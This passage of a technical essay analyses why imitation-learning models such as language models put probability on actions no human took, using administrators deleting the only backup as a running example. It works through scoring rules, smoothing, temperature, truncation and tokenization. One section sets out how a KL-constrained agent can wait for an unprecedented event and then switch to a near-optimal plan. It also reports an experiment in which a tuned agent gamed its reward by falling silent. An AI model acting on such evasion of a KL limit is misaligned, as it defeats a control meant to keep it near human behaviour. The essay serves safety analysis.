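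If the administrators have 100,000 possible spurious commands for every real one and the imitator is perfectly calibrated, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 0.02 − 0.0006 − 0.0054 = 0.014. At least 1.4 percent of the imitator's decisions would therefore be spurious.

However, new commands usually follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying the term 3e^(−s)/δ by r, the ratio between the most plausible unseen item and the average one. In this example, the bound drops to zero once r reaches about 25. A command to restart server 4,817 is surely more than 25 times as plausible as a random string when the record contains restarts of servers 4,816 and 4,818. So the theorem applies to arbitrary details, such as which ticket number a manager approved, but is of little use for systematic behavior.

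*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". These models are closer to an imitator that acts in a context. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the share of training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know" replaces the missing mass. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong.

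The guarantee needs a lot of data because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln n)/√n, where n is the number of examples. For the birthdays, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 19 percent with a billion examples and under 8 percent with a million. For the administrators, the subtracted term is 12 percent, which exceeds the 2 percent of actions that occur only once, so the guarantee doesn't establish any minimum error rate.

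Kalai and colleagues also explain why ordinary training tends to produce calibration. If the imitator's total probability on the actions above some threshold differs from the human total, raising or lowering all of those probabilities together would improve the training score, so training should remove the difference. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that gives up calibration, for instance by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks a precedent. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator does something similar when it hands a decision back to the demonstrator.

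Giving up calibration doesn't help if the imitator goes on inventing actions. Das and Srivastava keep sparsity and the assumption that every unseen action is equally likely to be real, but drop the one about equal expected probabilities. If at most K actions are real, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

m(spurious actions) ≥ m(U) × [1 − K/(δ|U|)]

where |U| is the number of unseen actions. With ten million real commands and a trillion unseen ones, at least 99.98 percent of the imitator's innovation is spurious at 95 percent confidence, whether or not it is calibrated. Their result connecting innovation back to the missing mass is much weaker, because it divides the missing mass by K + 1. For the administrators, it guarantees an innovation rate of only 2 × 10^-9.

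Das and Srivastava also trained simple models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They judged by hand whether each of about 900 generated texts could be a review, and asked four language models to judge as well. The share of texts that could not be reviews closely tracked the share that were new. This is weak evidence about more capable imitators, because models this simple often write nonsense when they depart from their training text. A good imitator of reviewers should be able to write new reviews, as people do all the time.

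### New actions and false precedents

A spurious action is a false precedent, because the imitator in effect treats it as something people do. A new action is legitimate novelty if people do take it at about the imitator's rate but didn't during the recorded period. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with an invented book title and a true, previously unwritten inequality between two numbers. Anyone who knows arithmetic can produce the inequality, but a book title is only right if the book exists.

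An action missing from the record of administrators' work may be legitimate, or it may be something honest administrators never do. Restarting a newly installed server, for example, is new but follows from what people do with servers. Suppose an administrator has to enter an approval number before wiping a disk. People enter numbers every day that have never appeared in the record, and each refers to a real approval. If the imitator enters a number from the email it has just read, the action is new but legitimate. If there was no approval and the imitator makes up a number in the right format, it has done something that honest administrators never do in that context. An auditor who pools all contexts counts both entries as the same new action.

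Deleting the only backup is neither of these, since people do it very occasionally but the imitator does it far too often.

The auditor can at least use new actions that people take after the record ends to tell an imitator that has learned the rules from one that scatters probability at random. The random imitator spreads 2 percent over 10^12 unseen commands, so each gets 2 × 10^-14. If the imitator that has learned the rules spread the same 2 percent evenly over the ten million commands that people would really type, each would get 2 × 10^-9, which is 100,000 times as much.

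## Why can a good average score hide a wrong tail?

Developers usually judge an imitator by its *held-out log-likelihood*, the average log probability that it gives to human decisions kept out of its training:

L = (1/n) Σ ln m(a|x), summed over the n held-out decisions

This score easily separates the two imitators that spread 2 percent of their probability over new commands. The one that has learned the rules gives each real new command 100,000 times as much probability as the random one does, so it scores ln(100,000) = 11.5 nats higher whenever a person types such a command. That happens in one decision in 50, so its average score is 0.23 nats higher.

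The random imitator loses because it gives too little probability to actions people take. The score is far less sensitive to giving too much probability to actions people don't take.

### What spurious actions cost

The penalty for spurious actions is tiny on held-out decisions, as it is in training. Suppose an imitator matches the human distribution except that it has moved a share ε of its probability to spurious actions. For every action that people do take, its probability m is then (1 − ε) times the human probability h. Each held-out decision therefore scores −ln(1 − ε), or about ε nats, lower than it would under a perfect copy. At ε = 10^-6, the difference is about one millionth of a nat per decision.

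The auditor can't detect a loss this small from the average score. Some decisions are routine and others are surprising, so their log probabilities vary. If we assume a standard deviation of 2 nats (the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure), the average over a million independent decisions has a sampling error of 2/√1,000,000 = 0.002 nats, which is 2,000 times the loss. To reduce the error to the size of the loss, she would need four trillion decisions, or four million years of the company's logs. By counting, she could detect the same fault in about three million decisions, provided she had named the class in advance.

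Even unlimited data would leave her without a reference level. The expected score is

−H − KL(human, imitator)

where H is the *entropy* of human behavior, the average of −ln h(a|x). A perfect copy scores −H, but nobody knows H. A score of −3.2 nats could come from a perfect copy of people whose entropy is 3.2 or a poor copy of people whose entropy is 3.0.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They derived a grammar with about 2.5 million weighted rules from 500,000 sentences in books, generated 7.5 million new sentences from it, and trained small language models on them. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the best possible *perplexity*, which is e^(−L), in effect the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The best possible value was 183.1, and a small GPT-2-type model reached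 192.8. On a sample of 1,100 word probabilities, the model's log probabilities accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the true ones.

The gap is only ln(192.8/183.1) = 0.05 nats per word, but it still allows the model to put up to about 5 percent of its probability on impossible words, because a model that puts a share δ there loses at least −ln(1 − δ) nats per word. The correlation can't lower that limit, because the sampled words came from sentences the grammar had generated, so none were impossible.

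### Comparing two imitators

The auditor could instead score two imitators on the same decisions and subtract one score from the other. The unknown entropy cancels, and so does much of the noise. The flawed imitator would score lower than a perfect copy of h by exactly −ln(1 − ε) on every decision, so she would see the difference at once.

She has no perfect copy, though, and an imitator can get the same improvement by dropping real behavior. Choose any class that happens to be absent from the test set, and let c be the probability that the imitator gives it. Delete the class and divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − c so that they sum to one. The probability of every decision in the test set goes up, and the score rises by

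−ln(1 − c) ≈ c

The human probability h does not appear in this formula. Deleting a spurious class and deleting a rare but real one bring the same gain if the imitator gave them the same probability. If the imitator puts 2 percent of its probability on actions absent from the test set, deleting all of them raises the score by 0.02 nats. This is 20,000 times the gain from removing the backup deletions alone, and for a good imitator most of the deleted probability belongs to things people really do. (Developers often cut off rare actions on purpose when they sample from a model, a practice that a later section takes up.)

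In theory, the expected log-score penalty for such deletions is infinite. The imitator gives a deleted action probability zero, so its score is minus infinity if a person takes that action even once. But a test set of a million decisions has only a 0.1 percent chance of including an action that people take once in a billion decisions, so an auditor will almost never see the penalty for deleting the rarest actions.

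A fair comparison needs a class of actions fixed in advance. Suppose two imitators differ only in that one deletes the only backup with probability 10^-6 and the other with probability 10^-9. If no person does so in a million test decisions, the total log-likelihood is about 1 nat higher for the second imitator, so the record is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under it. After three million such decisions, the difference is 3 nats, or a factor of about 20. This matches the rule of three, whose 5 percent is 1/20. For a named class, then, comparing likelihoods works only as well as counting, and it fails in the same way if someone picks the class after seeing which actions are missing.

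### Other scoring rules

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) shows that the problem affects every *proper scoring rule*, including the log score and any that give more weight to rare events. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

Treat the score as a penalty, so that lower is better, and write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of forecast P when the outcomes come from Q. Let G be the truth, F any other distribution, and M the mixture that takes a share λ from F and the rest from G. The proof uses propriety twice:

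1. When outcomes come from M, forecasting M is at least as good as forecasting G, so S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M).
2. When outcomes come from F, forecasting F is at least as good as forecasting M, so S(F, F) ≤ S(M, F).

Splitting the expectations over M in the first line into their F and G parts, and then using the second line, gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The last bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the score penalty for contamination shrinks to zero along with its share. For example, suppose G is administrators who delete the only backup once in a billion decisions, and F is someone who always deletes it. Under the log score, the last bracket is −ln(10^-9) = 20.7 nats. Mixing in F with a share of 10^-6 makes deletion about 1,000 times as likely but worsens the expected score by at most 0.00002 nats, and the actual penalty is about a twentieth of that. The theorem assumes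 that all the expected scores are finite. This excludes the log score when people never take the action, but the calculation with ε covers that case.

Brehmer and Strokorb wrote for forecasters of extreme values such as large financial losses, where the tail means the largest outcomes. These forecasters had already tried scores that give extra weight to the tail. The theorem still holds for any fixed weight, and a larger weight multiplies the sampling noise as well as the difference in scores. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) suggests a possible solution: require a forecast to do well under several scoring rules at once, since a wrong tail that barely affects the score under one rule may affect it more under another. But for simply checking whether the tail is right or wrong, according to the paper, scoring rules offer no advantage. *Distributional Regression with Tabular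 Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning for recent prediction models and adds that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the true distribution gets the best expected score. But a distribution with a very different tail can come so close to that score that no realistic test set would reveal the difference.

### An experiment with a known truth

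Ordinary text can't show whether trained models actually have wrong tails, because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) therefore treated one language model's probabilities as the true ones and trained other models to imitate it. The experiment is now old and the models were small. They were versions of GPT-2, a design from 2019, and an LSTM, an earlier type of network.

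The researchers first trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web. The sentences it generates form an artificial language in which anyone can calculate the exact probability of any string. Most of these sentences are too rare for anyone to estimate their probabilities by counting. One sample, "so what's going to happen?", has a probability of about 3 × 10^-8, and a longer one about fisheries and a financial crisis has a probability of about 10^-18.

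The learners started from random weights and trained on a million sentences of this language. LeBrun and colleagues then drew 500,000 new sentences and calculated the error of the learner on each:

error = ln(learner's probability) − ln(true probability)

Both types of learner gave most of the new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. But on the training sentences, the medium GPT-2's error had almost vanished after about five passes through the data, for both common and rare sentences, so an auditor who tested only on those would have seen an excellent match.

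With more training data (30 million sentences), the medium GPT-2's perplexity on new sentences fell from 25.4 to 21.6, but its underestimation leveled off without disappearing. The same happened when the learner trained on ordinary text before seeing the artificial language. Long sentences are usually rare, and small errors accumulate over many words, but the errors on these sentences were larger than accumulation alone would produce.

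Part of this result would occur with any imperfect learner, because the error averaged over sentences drawn from the truth equals −KL(truth, learner), which is negative unless the two match. The average error can also be negative within a group of equally rare sentences even when the learner gives the group the right total probability. For example, if the learner gives one of two such sentences 1.5 times its true probability and the other 0.5 times, the total is correct but the average error is −0.14 nats. The error curves alone therefore don't show that rare sentences lost probability as a group.

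LeBrun and colleagues got better evidence by applying 30 random edits in succession to each of the 500,000 test sentences. Each edit swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token (a word or piece of a word). They then calculated the probability of each of the 15 million resulting strings under both the true distribution and the medium GPT-2 trained on 30 million sentences. The model's probabilities were about right after a few edits and too high after more. Among strings with the same low true probability, the model underestimated the real sentences and overestimated the heavily edited ones. It also overestimated strings of randomly chosen tokens. It did not overestimate the most common sentences, so the probability missing from rare real sentences had not gone to them.

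These scores are for individual strings, so they don't measure the total probability of all ill-formed strings. An ill-formed sentence also isn't the same as a harmful action, though the two can overlap for administrators. A command with one word replaced may still run and delete the wrong backup.

LeBrun and colleagues also varied the artificial language. The learners' errors were worse when the language's next words were more predictable, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the learners spread probability too evenly. The researchers expected their set-up to make the task easier, because the learner and the generator of the language were the same kind of model. They acknowledged that a language generated by GPT-2 probably has less structure than a human one, which may affect the results, and called for experiments on sources with more explicit structure. Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar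 is such a source, but they broke the models' errors down by type of word rather than by rarity.

Newer evidence comes from models that generate graphs, which are networks of points and links that can represent molecules. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) compares how often small patterns occur in the training graphs and in the generated ones. On the MUTAG dataset, the rank correlation between the two was 0.91 for frequent patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. On every dataset, some rare patterns never appeared in the generated graphs. This supports the finding that models underproduce the real tail, though some patterns may be absent only because the generated sample was finite. It doesn't show whether the lost probability went to ill-formed outputs.

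### Distances that favor a missing tail

Another way to test an imitator is to draw samples from it and measure how far their action frequencies are from the human ones, rather than score human decisions by the probability the imitator assigns to them. With few samples, this can rank an imitator that never takes rare actions above one that matches human probabilities exactly.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) encountered this problem while training language models to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. An obvious reward scores a group of 64 responses by the total variation distance between their frequencies and the stated distribution. Their counterexample has one common outcome with probability 0.9 and 64 rare outcomes that share the remaining 0.1 equally, so each rare outcome has probability of about 0.0016.

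A model that always gives the common outcome is at a distance of exactly 0.1, whatever the sample size. A perfect model does slightly worse on average:

- Each rare outcome has a (1 − 0.1/64)^64 = 0.905 chance of being absent from the 64 draws. When it does appear, its frequency is at least 1/64, or ten times its true probability. Together the rare outcomes contribute 0.1 × 0.905 = 0.0905 to the expected distance.
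- The frequency of the common outcome varies around 0.9 and contributes another 0.0151.

The total is 0.1056, so the model that has lost the whole tail scores better on this distance. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution confirms these numbers. In this example, 100 draws are enough to reverse the ranking, because they lower the perfect model's expected distance to 0.097.

The administrators' tail is much harder to sample. Suppose 98 percent of their behavior consists of 10,000 equally likely commands, and the other 2 percent is spread evenly over ten million rarer ones. Even if the auditor knew all these probabilities, a million samples from a perfect imitator would be at an expected distance of about 0.059 from them. The same number of samples from an imitator that never produced a rare command would be closer, at about 0.051.

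When Arabi and colleagues evaluate a model, they subtract the expected distance of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. This makes the bias visible because the model without a tail then scores 0.1 − 0.1056 = −0.0056, which is better than a perfect sampler would score on average and should raise suspicion. But the correction requires knowing the true distribution, which the auditor doesn't.

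Training with small groups of responses can also inflate the tail. Arabi and colleagues tested a reward that depends only on whether an outcome was too rare or too frequent among the other 63 responses. An outcome with a true probability of 0.001 counts as too rare if it is absent from them and too frequent if it appears even once, because its frequency is then at least 1/63. Training raises its probability until the two cases are equally likely, at about ln 2/63 = 0.011, which is about 11 times the correct value. On distributions with many rare outcomes, the median distance from the target ended at 0.60 with this reward and 0.10 with their preferred reward, which also depends on the size of the error.

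The preferred reward is based on the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. When estimating how common a response's outcome is, it excludes that response. Including the response would nearly double the reward's bias toward the most common outcomes. The remaining bias comes from subtracting the group's average reward during training, and it still pushes the probabilities of the very rarest outcomes toward zero. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, training with groups of 64 would in theory bring the probability of heads to zero. In practice, the trained model gave heads a probability of 4.1 percent, down from 67.8 percent before training but still about eight times the correct value.

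Squaring makes errors in small probabilities count for even less. The one-percentage-point error in the probability of restarting a service adds 2 × 10^-4 to the squared distance, while the thousandfold error in the probability of deleting the only backup adds 2 × 10^-12.

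## Where do actions without human precedent come from?

An imitator can give probability to deleting the only backup even though nobody in its record ever did so. Some of that probability comes from the function that turns scores into probabilities, and some from a model too small to represent what people do. Some is a reasonable response to situations that the record doesn't cover. The rest comes from settings that developers choose after training. (The way models divide text into tokens also matters, and the next section covers it.)

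### Smoothing

Most imitators compute a score z(a) for each action and convert the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

m(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b), summed over all actions b

An exponential is never zero, so m(a) is never zero either. Suppose there are V actions, and the highest and lowest possible scores differ by R. Each of the V terms in the denominator is at most e^R times the numerator, so

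m(a) ≥ e^(−R)/V

With V = 50,000 and R = 20, the floor is about 4 × 10^-14. That is negligible for one action, but small probabilities add up. If only one action is right in some context and it scores 20 higher than each of the others, each wrong action has a probability of about 2 × 10^-9, and the 49,999 wrong actions together have a probability of about 10^-4.

Functions other than softmax can output exact zeros. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that softmax balances high scores against entropy, and that the entropy term keeps every probability above zero. Replacing entropy with a quadratic penalty produces *sparsemax*, which assigns low-scoring actions a probability of exactly zero. But under maximum likelihood, the loss is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an action that appears in the data.

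The same penalty gives a softmax model a reason to keep its small probabilities well above the floor. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that unless a model can work out exactly which words people never use in a context, it has to hedge by giving some probability to all of them. They describe the result as a mixture:

m = λh + (1 − λ)Q

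Here λ is close to one and Q is a nearly uniform distribution over all words.

Designers of older word-sequence models added Q on purpose. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four by counting what followed those four words in its training text. Most combinations never occur there, so the raw counts assign zero probability to much ordinary language, and designers fill the gaps with a *smoothing* distribution, Q. Hewitt and colleagues show a sample from a 5-gram model with uniform smoothing. It reads like normal text until the model draws a word that never followed the previous four in the training text. The sample then turns into nonsense, because the training text has no examples of what follows that word in its new context. The designer of a 5-gram model knows λ and Q and can remove them, but nobody knows either for a neural imitator, where the mixture is only an idealization.

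### How small errors add up

Suppose the imitator gives spurious actions a total probability of 10^-4 at every step. The probability that it takes at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 10^-4)^1,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095

or about 9.5 percent. Over 10,000 steps it is 63 percent.

This calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. But a spurious action puts the imitator in a context that no person has ever been in, and its later predictions may get worse. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that text from two early models became less predictable as it got longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same in models with up to about 70 billion parameters, while human text stayed about equally predictable throughout. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the large models' text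 lost predictability about as fast as the small models' text. On computer code, larger models did moderately better.

Cao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the Good-Turing estimate G. In their simplified model, a generator goes off course when it produces a token that it saw only once in training, so its risk per step is G. If the j-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/j^b, then G falls like n^(1/b − 1) as the number n of training tokens grows. They measured b at about 1.5 for code, so reducing the risk tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. For ordinary text, b is near 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data barely helps. The measured exponents were close to these predictions, but Cao and colleagues want to see more data sets before relying on the connection.

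Their measure is the spread of the model's predictions, so it doesn't count spurious actions directly. Tuning a model to follow instructions reduces this spread and makes it too small in the largest models. The drift toward nonsense is therefore mainly a problem for plain imitators.

### Too few dimensions

A language model summarizes the context as a list of d numbers, called the *hidden state*. It computes each token's score as a weighted sum of those numbers, with fixed weights for each token. Since d is usually much smaller than the number of tokens, V, the model can't produce every possible distribution, a limit called the *softmax bottleneck*. A table of the model's log probabilities for all tokens in many contexts has rank at most d + 1, while the same table for humans could have rank V.

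Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a toy model with d = 1 and three tokens, which we can treat as actions A, B and C. Their weights are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. Because A's weight lies between the other two, its probability is tied to theirs in every context:

m(A) = m(B)^0.62 × m(C)^0.38

Suppose that in one context people choose B 70 percent of the time, C 30 percent and A never. With these weights, the best fit under maximum likelihood gives A about 33 percent, B 50 percent and C 17 percent. The model can't give A a probability near zero without doing the same to B or C. More examples from this context wouldn't help unless the weights changed, and the weights also have to work for every other context.

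Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and it is unclear how much of their error comes from this bottleneck. Finlayson and colleagues built a sampler that uses the weights to reject tokens whose true probability might be zero, and tested it on versions of GPT-2. Applying more of the constraints from the weights made the output more similar to human text, which suggests the bottleneck causes some errors. But no sampler was best at every model size, and human raters preferred the new one only narrowly, by 43 to 38 percent in one comparison and 48 to 47 in another.

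### Uncertainty about new situations

Even an imitator with unlimited capacity would give some probability to spurious actions. Suppose the company receives its first court order to hand over a server. No administrator in the record has faced this, so the record is consistent with many different responses. Ruling out all but one would be overconfident, so the imitator has to spread its probability, and some will go to things no administrator would do.

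Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues (2024) makes this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every computer program that could predict the administrators' actions. It gives each program a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every decision. Its own prediction is the weighted average. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly. The proof then goes as follows:

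1. Take any program that predicts the administrators, and let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first court order.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts some simple behavior, such as wiping every disk.
3. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits, which is enough to describe E and the behavior, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
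4. Both programs have made identical predictions about every decision so far, so the record can't have changed the ratio of their weights.
5. Every program has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

The imitator must give the simple behavior at least this much probability, even if no administrator would ever consider it. With Δ = 20, the minimum is about 10^-6. This minimum applies to the whole course of behavior after E, however long it lasts, because the 20-bit penalty is applied only once. By contrast, an imitator with an independent 10^-6 chance of wiping a disk at each step would wipe 1,000 in a row with probability 10^-6000.

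In the theorem, the agent has its own objective, and the simple behavior is to search for a plan that scores close to the maximum. A short program can describe this search even if the plan it finds is very complicated. Δ therefore counts the bits needed to describe E, the objective and a number that sets when the search stops, plus a small constant. Cohen and colleagues admit that the length of the stopping number is hard to interpret. An agent limited only by its KL divergence from the imitator can wait for E and then switch to a near-optimal plan, which adds at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to that divergence.

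Collecting more data helps very little. After the first court order, the second has a precedent, but there are always other firsts, and some are easy to describe, such as the company's billionth decision. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How much this matters depends on Δ and on how an agent uses the imitator. If Δ is 100 bits, the imitator is guaranteed to give the behavior a probability of at least about 10^-30. At that probability, an agent that only samples from the imitator would almost never show the behavior, and a quantilizer with f = 0.01 could raise the probability only to about 10^-28. But an agent with a KL limit of 70 nats could adopt the behavior with certainty.

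The experiment with Mixtral, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing, also shows that starting an unusual behavior uses more of the KL limit than continuing it. The agent used a large part of its limit on its first few messages. After those, Mixtral itself gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit. This halved the average divergence allowed per token, yet empty messages became more frequent under the 20-nat limit and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat limit. GPT-3.5, an older language model, judged the base model's teaching to be better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons.

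This experiment shows that a real imitator can readily continue a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, once something has pushed it into that pattern. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, nobody measured the description lengths, and a chat with a student isn't unprecedented. Silence was probably close to optimal for the reward, but it was simple for other reasons, so the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal behavior has a short description. The evidence also comes from only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

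### Temperature

Developers often adjust an imitator's probabilities when they sample from it. The most common adjustment divides every score by a *temperature* T before applying softmax, which is the same as

m_T(a) = m(a)^(1/T) / Σ m(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of one leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the only two actions are deleting the backup, with m = 10^-6, and doing anything else. At T = 1.5, the numerator for deletion is (10^-6)^(2/3) = 10^-4 and the denominator is almost exactly one, so deletion becomes 100 times as likely. The increase is larger for a perfect imitator, whose m rises from 10^-9 to 10^-6, so raising the temperature alone produces the thousandfold overestimate in the running example.

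Temperature can greatly change the total probability of rare actions when there are many of them. In the administrators example, 10,000 common commands are equally likely, and ten million rare ones share 2 percent of the probability. The rare commands' share rises to 43 percent at T = 1.5 and falls to 0.02 percent at T = 0.7. Low temperature suppresses spurious actions, but the suppression depends only on m, so real actions of the same probability are suppressed equally.

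Developers apply the formula separately at each step, which gives a different distribution from applying it to whole sequences. According to Cao and colleagues, applying it to whole sequences could in theory correct the spread of a model's output without worsening its log score, but this requires a sum over every possible sequence, which is far too large to compute.

### Truncation

Developers can also delete the tail outright. At each step, a *truncation* rule keeps some tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what is left. These are the common rules:

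- *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens.
- *Nucleus sampling*, or *top-p*, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.
- *Min-p* keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as probable as the top one.
- *ε-sampling* keeps every token above a fixed probability.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling on the grounds that the low-probability tails of language models are unreliable. Hewitt and colleagues explain truncation as removing smoothing. They treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution, Q, so a word that people never use gets its probability only from Q. If Q makes up at most 20 percent of the mixture and is spread evenly over 50,000 words, each such word gets at most 4 × 10^-6, and a cutoff above that removes them all.

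Finlayson and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee without assuming a mixture. Suppose the imitator gives every action at least e^(−δ) times its human probability. An action that people never take can then get at most 1 − e^(−δ), because the real actions together get at least e^(−δ). A cutoff at 1 − e^(−δ) therefore removes all such actions, but it can also remove real ones. If the imitator may underestimate by as much as 10 percent, the cutoff is also 10 percent, which removes most of what people do only occasionally.

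Both guarantees protect only against spurious actions, so truncation can still remove real ones. The administrators' ten million rare commands each have a probability of 2 × 10^-9, so a cutoff of 4 × 10^-6 removes them all, though together they make up 2 percent of human behavior. If the imitator gives a spurious deletion a probability of 10^-6, any cutoff that removes it also removes the real commands. Top-p can even remove fairly common choices. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p with p = 0.95 allows no other word.

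Truncation can also fail to remove a rare action, because it is applied one step at a time. An action made of 20 steps, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about 10^-6, yet all of these rules would normally keep every step. If top-p with p = 0.9 removes alternatives that hold a tenth of the probability at each step, rescaling makes the whole action about eight times as likely.

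Evidence is mixed on whether the deleted tail is mostly smoothing. Hewitt and colleagues support that account with their finding that people judged long documents more plausible when an entropy-adaptive cutoff had removed the tail. LeBrun and colleagues' finding that models overestimate the probability of garbled sentences also fits. But Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against it in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. They checked how often the next token in human text fell outside the cutoffs of five open models. If the tail were mostly smoothing, people would choose from it much less often than the models do.

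| Rule | Model probability removed | Human choices removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

People chose from the deleted tail at least as often as the models would have, so smoothing probably doesn't account for most of that tail. However, Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this agreement doesn't show that the models are calibrated, since a model can give the tail the right total probability but spread it over the wrong words. The percentages are also too coarse to reveal a spurious share of 10^-4 per step. Smoothing could therefore still explain the rarest actions, which are the ones that matter for the backups.

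The deleted choices also tend to be words that carry the meaning of a sentence. In a separate test on GPT-2 with k = 10, the cutoff excluded 42 percent of the tokens in content words such as nouns and verbs, and 12 percent of those in function words such as "the".

### Testing what the company runs

To find out how often the deployed imitator deletes backups, an auditor has to test it with the company's own temperature and truncation settings, in the order the company applies them. In the administrators example, with T = 1.5 and top-p at 0.9, the imitator keeps about 9,200 of the common commands and none of the rare ones if truncation comes first, but all the common commands and almost eight million rare ones if temperature comes first. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) illustrates how much a high temperature can weaken truncation. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the paper's own truncation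 rule kept only "Paris" even at T = 5, while the other rules it compared let in irrelevant tokens.

She also can't rely on the settings the developer reports. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that software libraries may apply default truncation on top of the rule a user selects.

Even two reasonable sampler settings soon produce different outputs. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) ran one small model on 200 math problems with both min-p and top-p, using shared random draws to keep the outputs identical for as long as possible. By 256 tokens, 73 percent of the pairs had diverged, and by 1,024 tokens, 93.5 percent had. Accuracy barely changed in the comparisons where they measured it, so similar benchmark scores don't show that two settings produce the same distribution. To guarantee that two settings differ by at most 0.1 on any outcome over 1,024 tokens, the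 probabilities they keep at each step must agree to within about one part in 10,000 on average. Small differences accumulate over many tokens, just as a spurious share of 10^-4 grows to 9.5 percent.

Held-out log-likelihood usually can't test how well the deployed imitator's probabilities match human behavior, because truncation gives some human choices probability zero (about one token in 11 at p = 0.9). To get a finite score, the developer has to use the probabilities from before truncation, which can differ greatly from the ones used to choose the imitator's actions.

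## How does tokenization create outputs people never produce?

Most language models write text in tokens from a fixed list, and several token sequences can usually produce the same text. An imitator gives some probability to each sequence, although its training data contain only one.

### One text, many encodings

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "cab" as an example. If the available tokens are a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, the word can be split in four ways: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b.

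The *tokenizer*, the program that turns text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way. Most tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single characters or bytes and merges neighbors according to a ranked list. Suppose the list is c+a, then a+b, then ca+b. The tokenizer turns c/a/b into ca/b and then into cab. This final result is the *canonical* encoding of the word, and the other three possible encodings, c/a/b, ca/b and c/ab, are *non-canonical*. The canonical encoding doesn't always look natural. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into T/hing, although Th and ing are both on its list.

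All training text goes through the tokenizer, so non-canonical sequences can't occur in it. But softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the imitator produces such sequences anyway. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, asked models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short texts, 100 times each. A Qwen model wrote the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it split two words differently. At per-token prices, the second version would cost 7.7 percent more. Commercial models from the GPT and Claude families also produced identical texts with different token counts.

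An auditor who compares token sequences will count the non-canonical version as a spurious action, even though the reader gets the same German sentence. She can avoid this counting error by turning the imitator's output back into text before she counts anything. But if tokenization leads the imitator to write text, or take an action, that no person would, the error is in the imitator's behavior, and turning the output back into text won't remove it.

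### Adding up the encodings

The imitator's probability for a text s is the sum over all its encodings t:

m(s) = Σ m(t)

Suppose an imitator gives the single token cab a probability of 0.0090, and gives the same word split into tokens as ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001. The word's total probability is 0.0100, so counting only the canonical encoding, cab, understates it by 10 percent.

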